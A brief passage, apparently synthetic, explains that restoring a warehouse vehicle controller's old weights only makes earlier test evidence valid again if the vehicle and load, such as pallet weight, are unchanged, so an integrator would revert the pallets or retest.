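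Restoring the controller's old weights makes the old evidence valid again only if the rest of the vehicle and its load are the same as when that evidence was collected. If the warehouse started using heavier pallets when it installed the new version, the old controller has never driven with them. The integrator would have to go back to the lighter pallets too, or test the old controller with the heavier ones.
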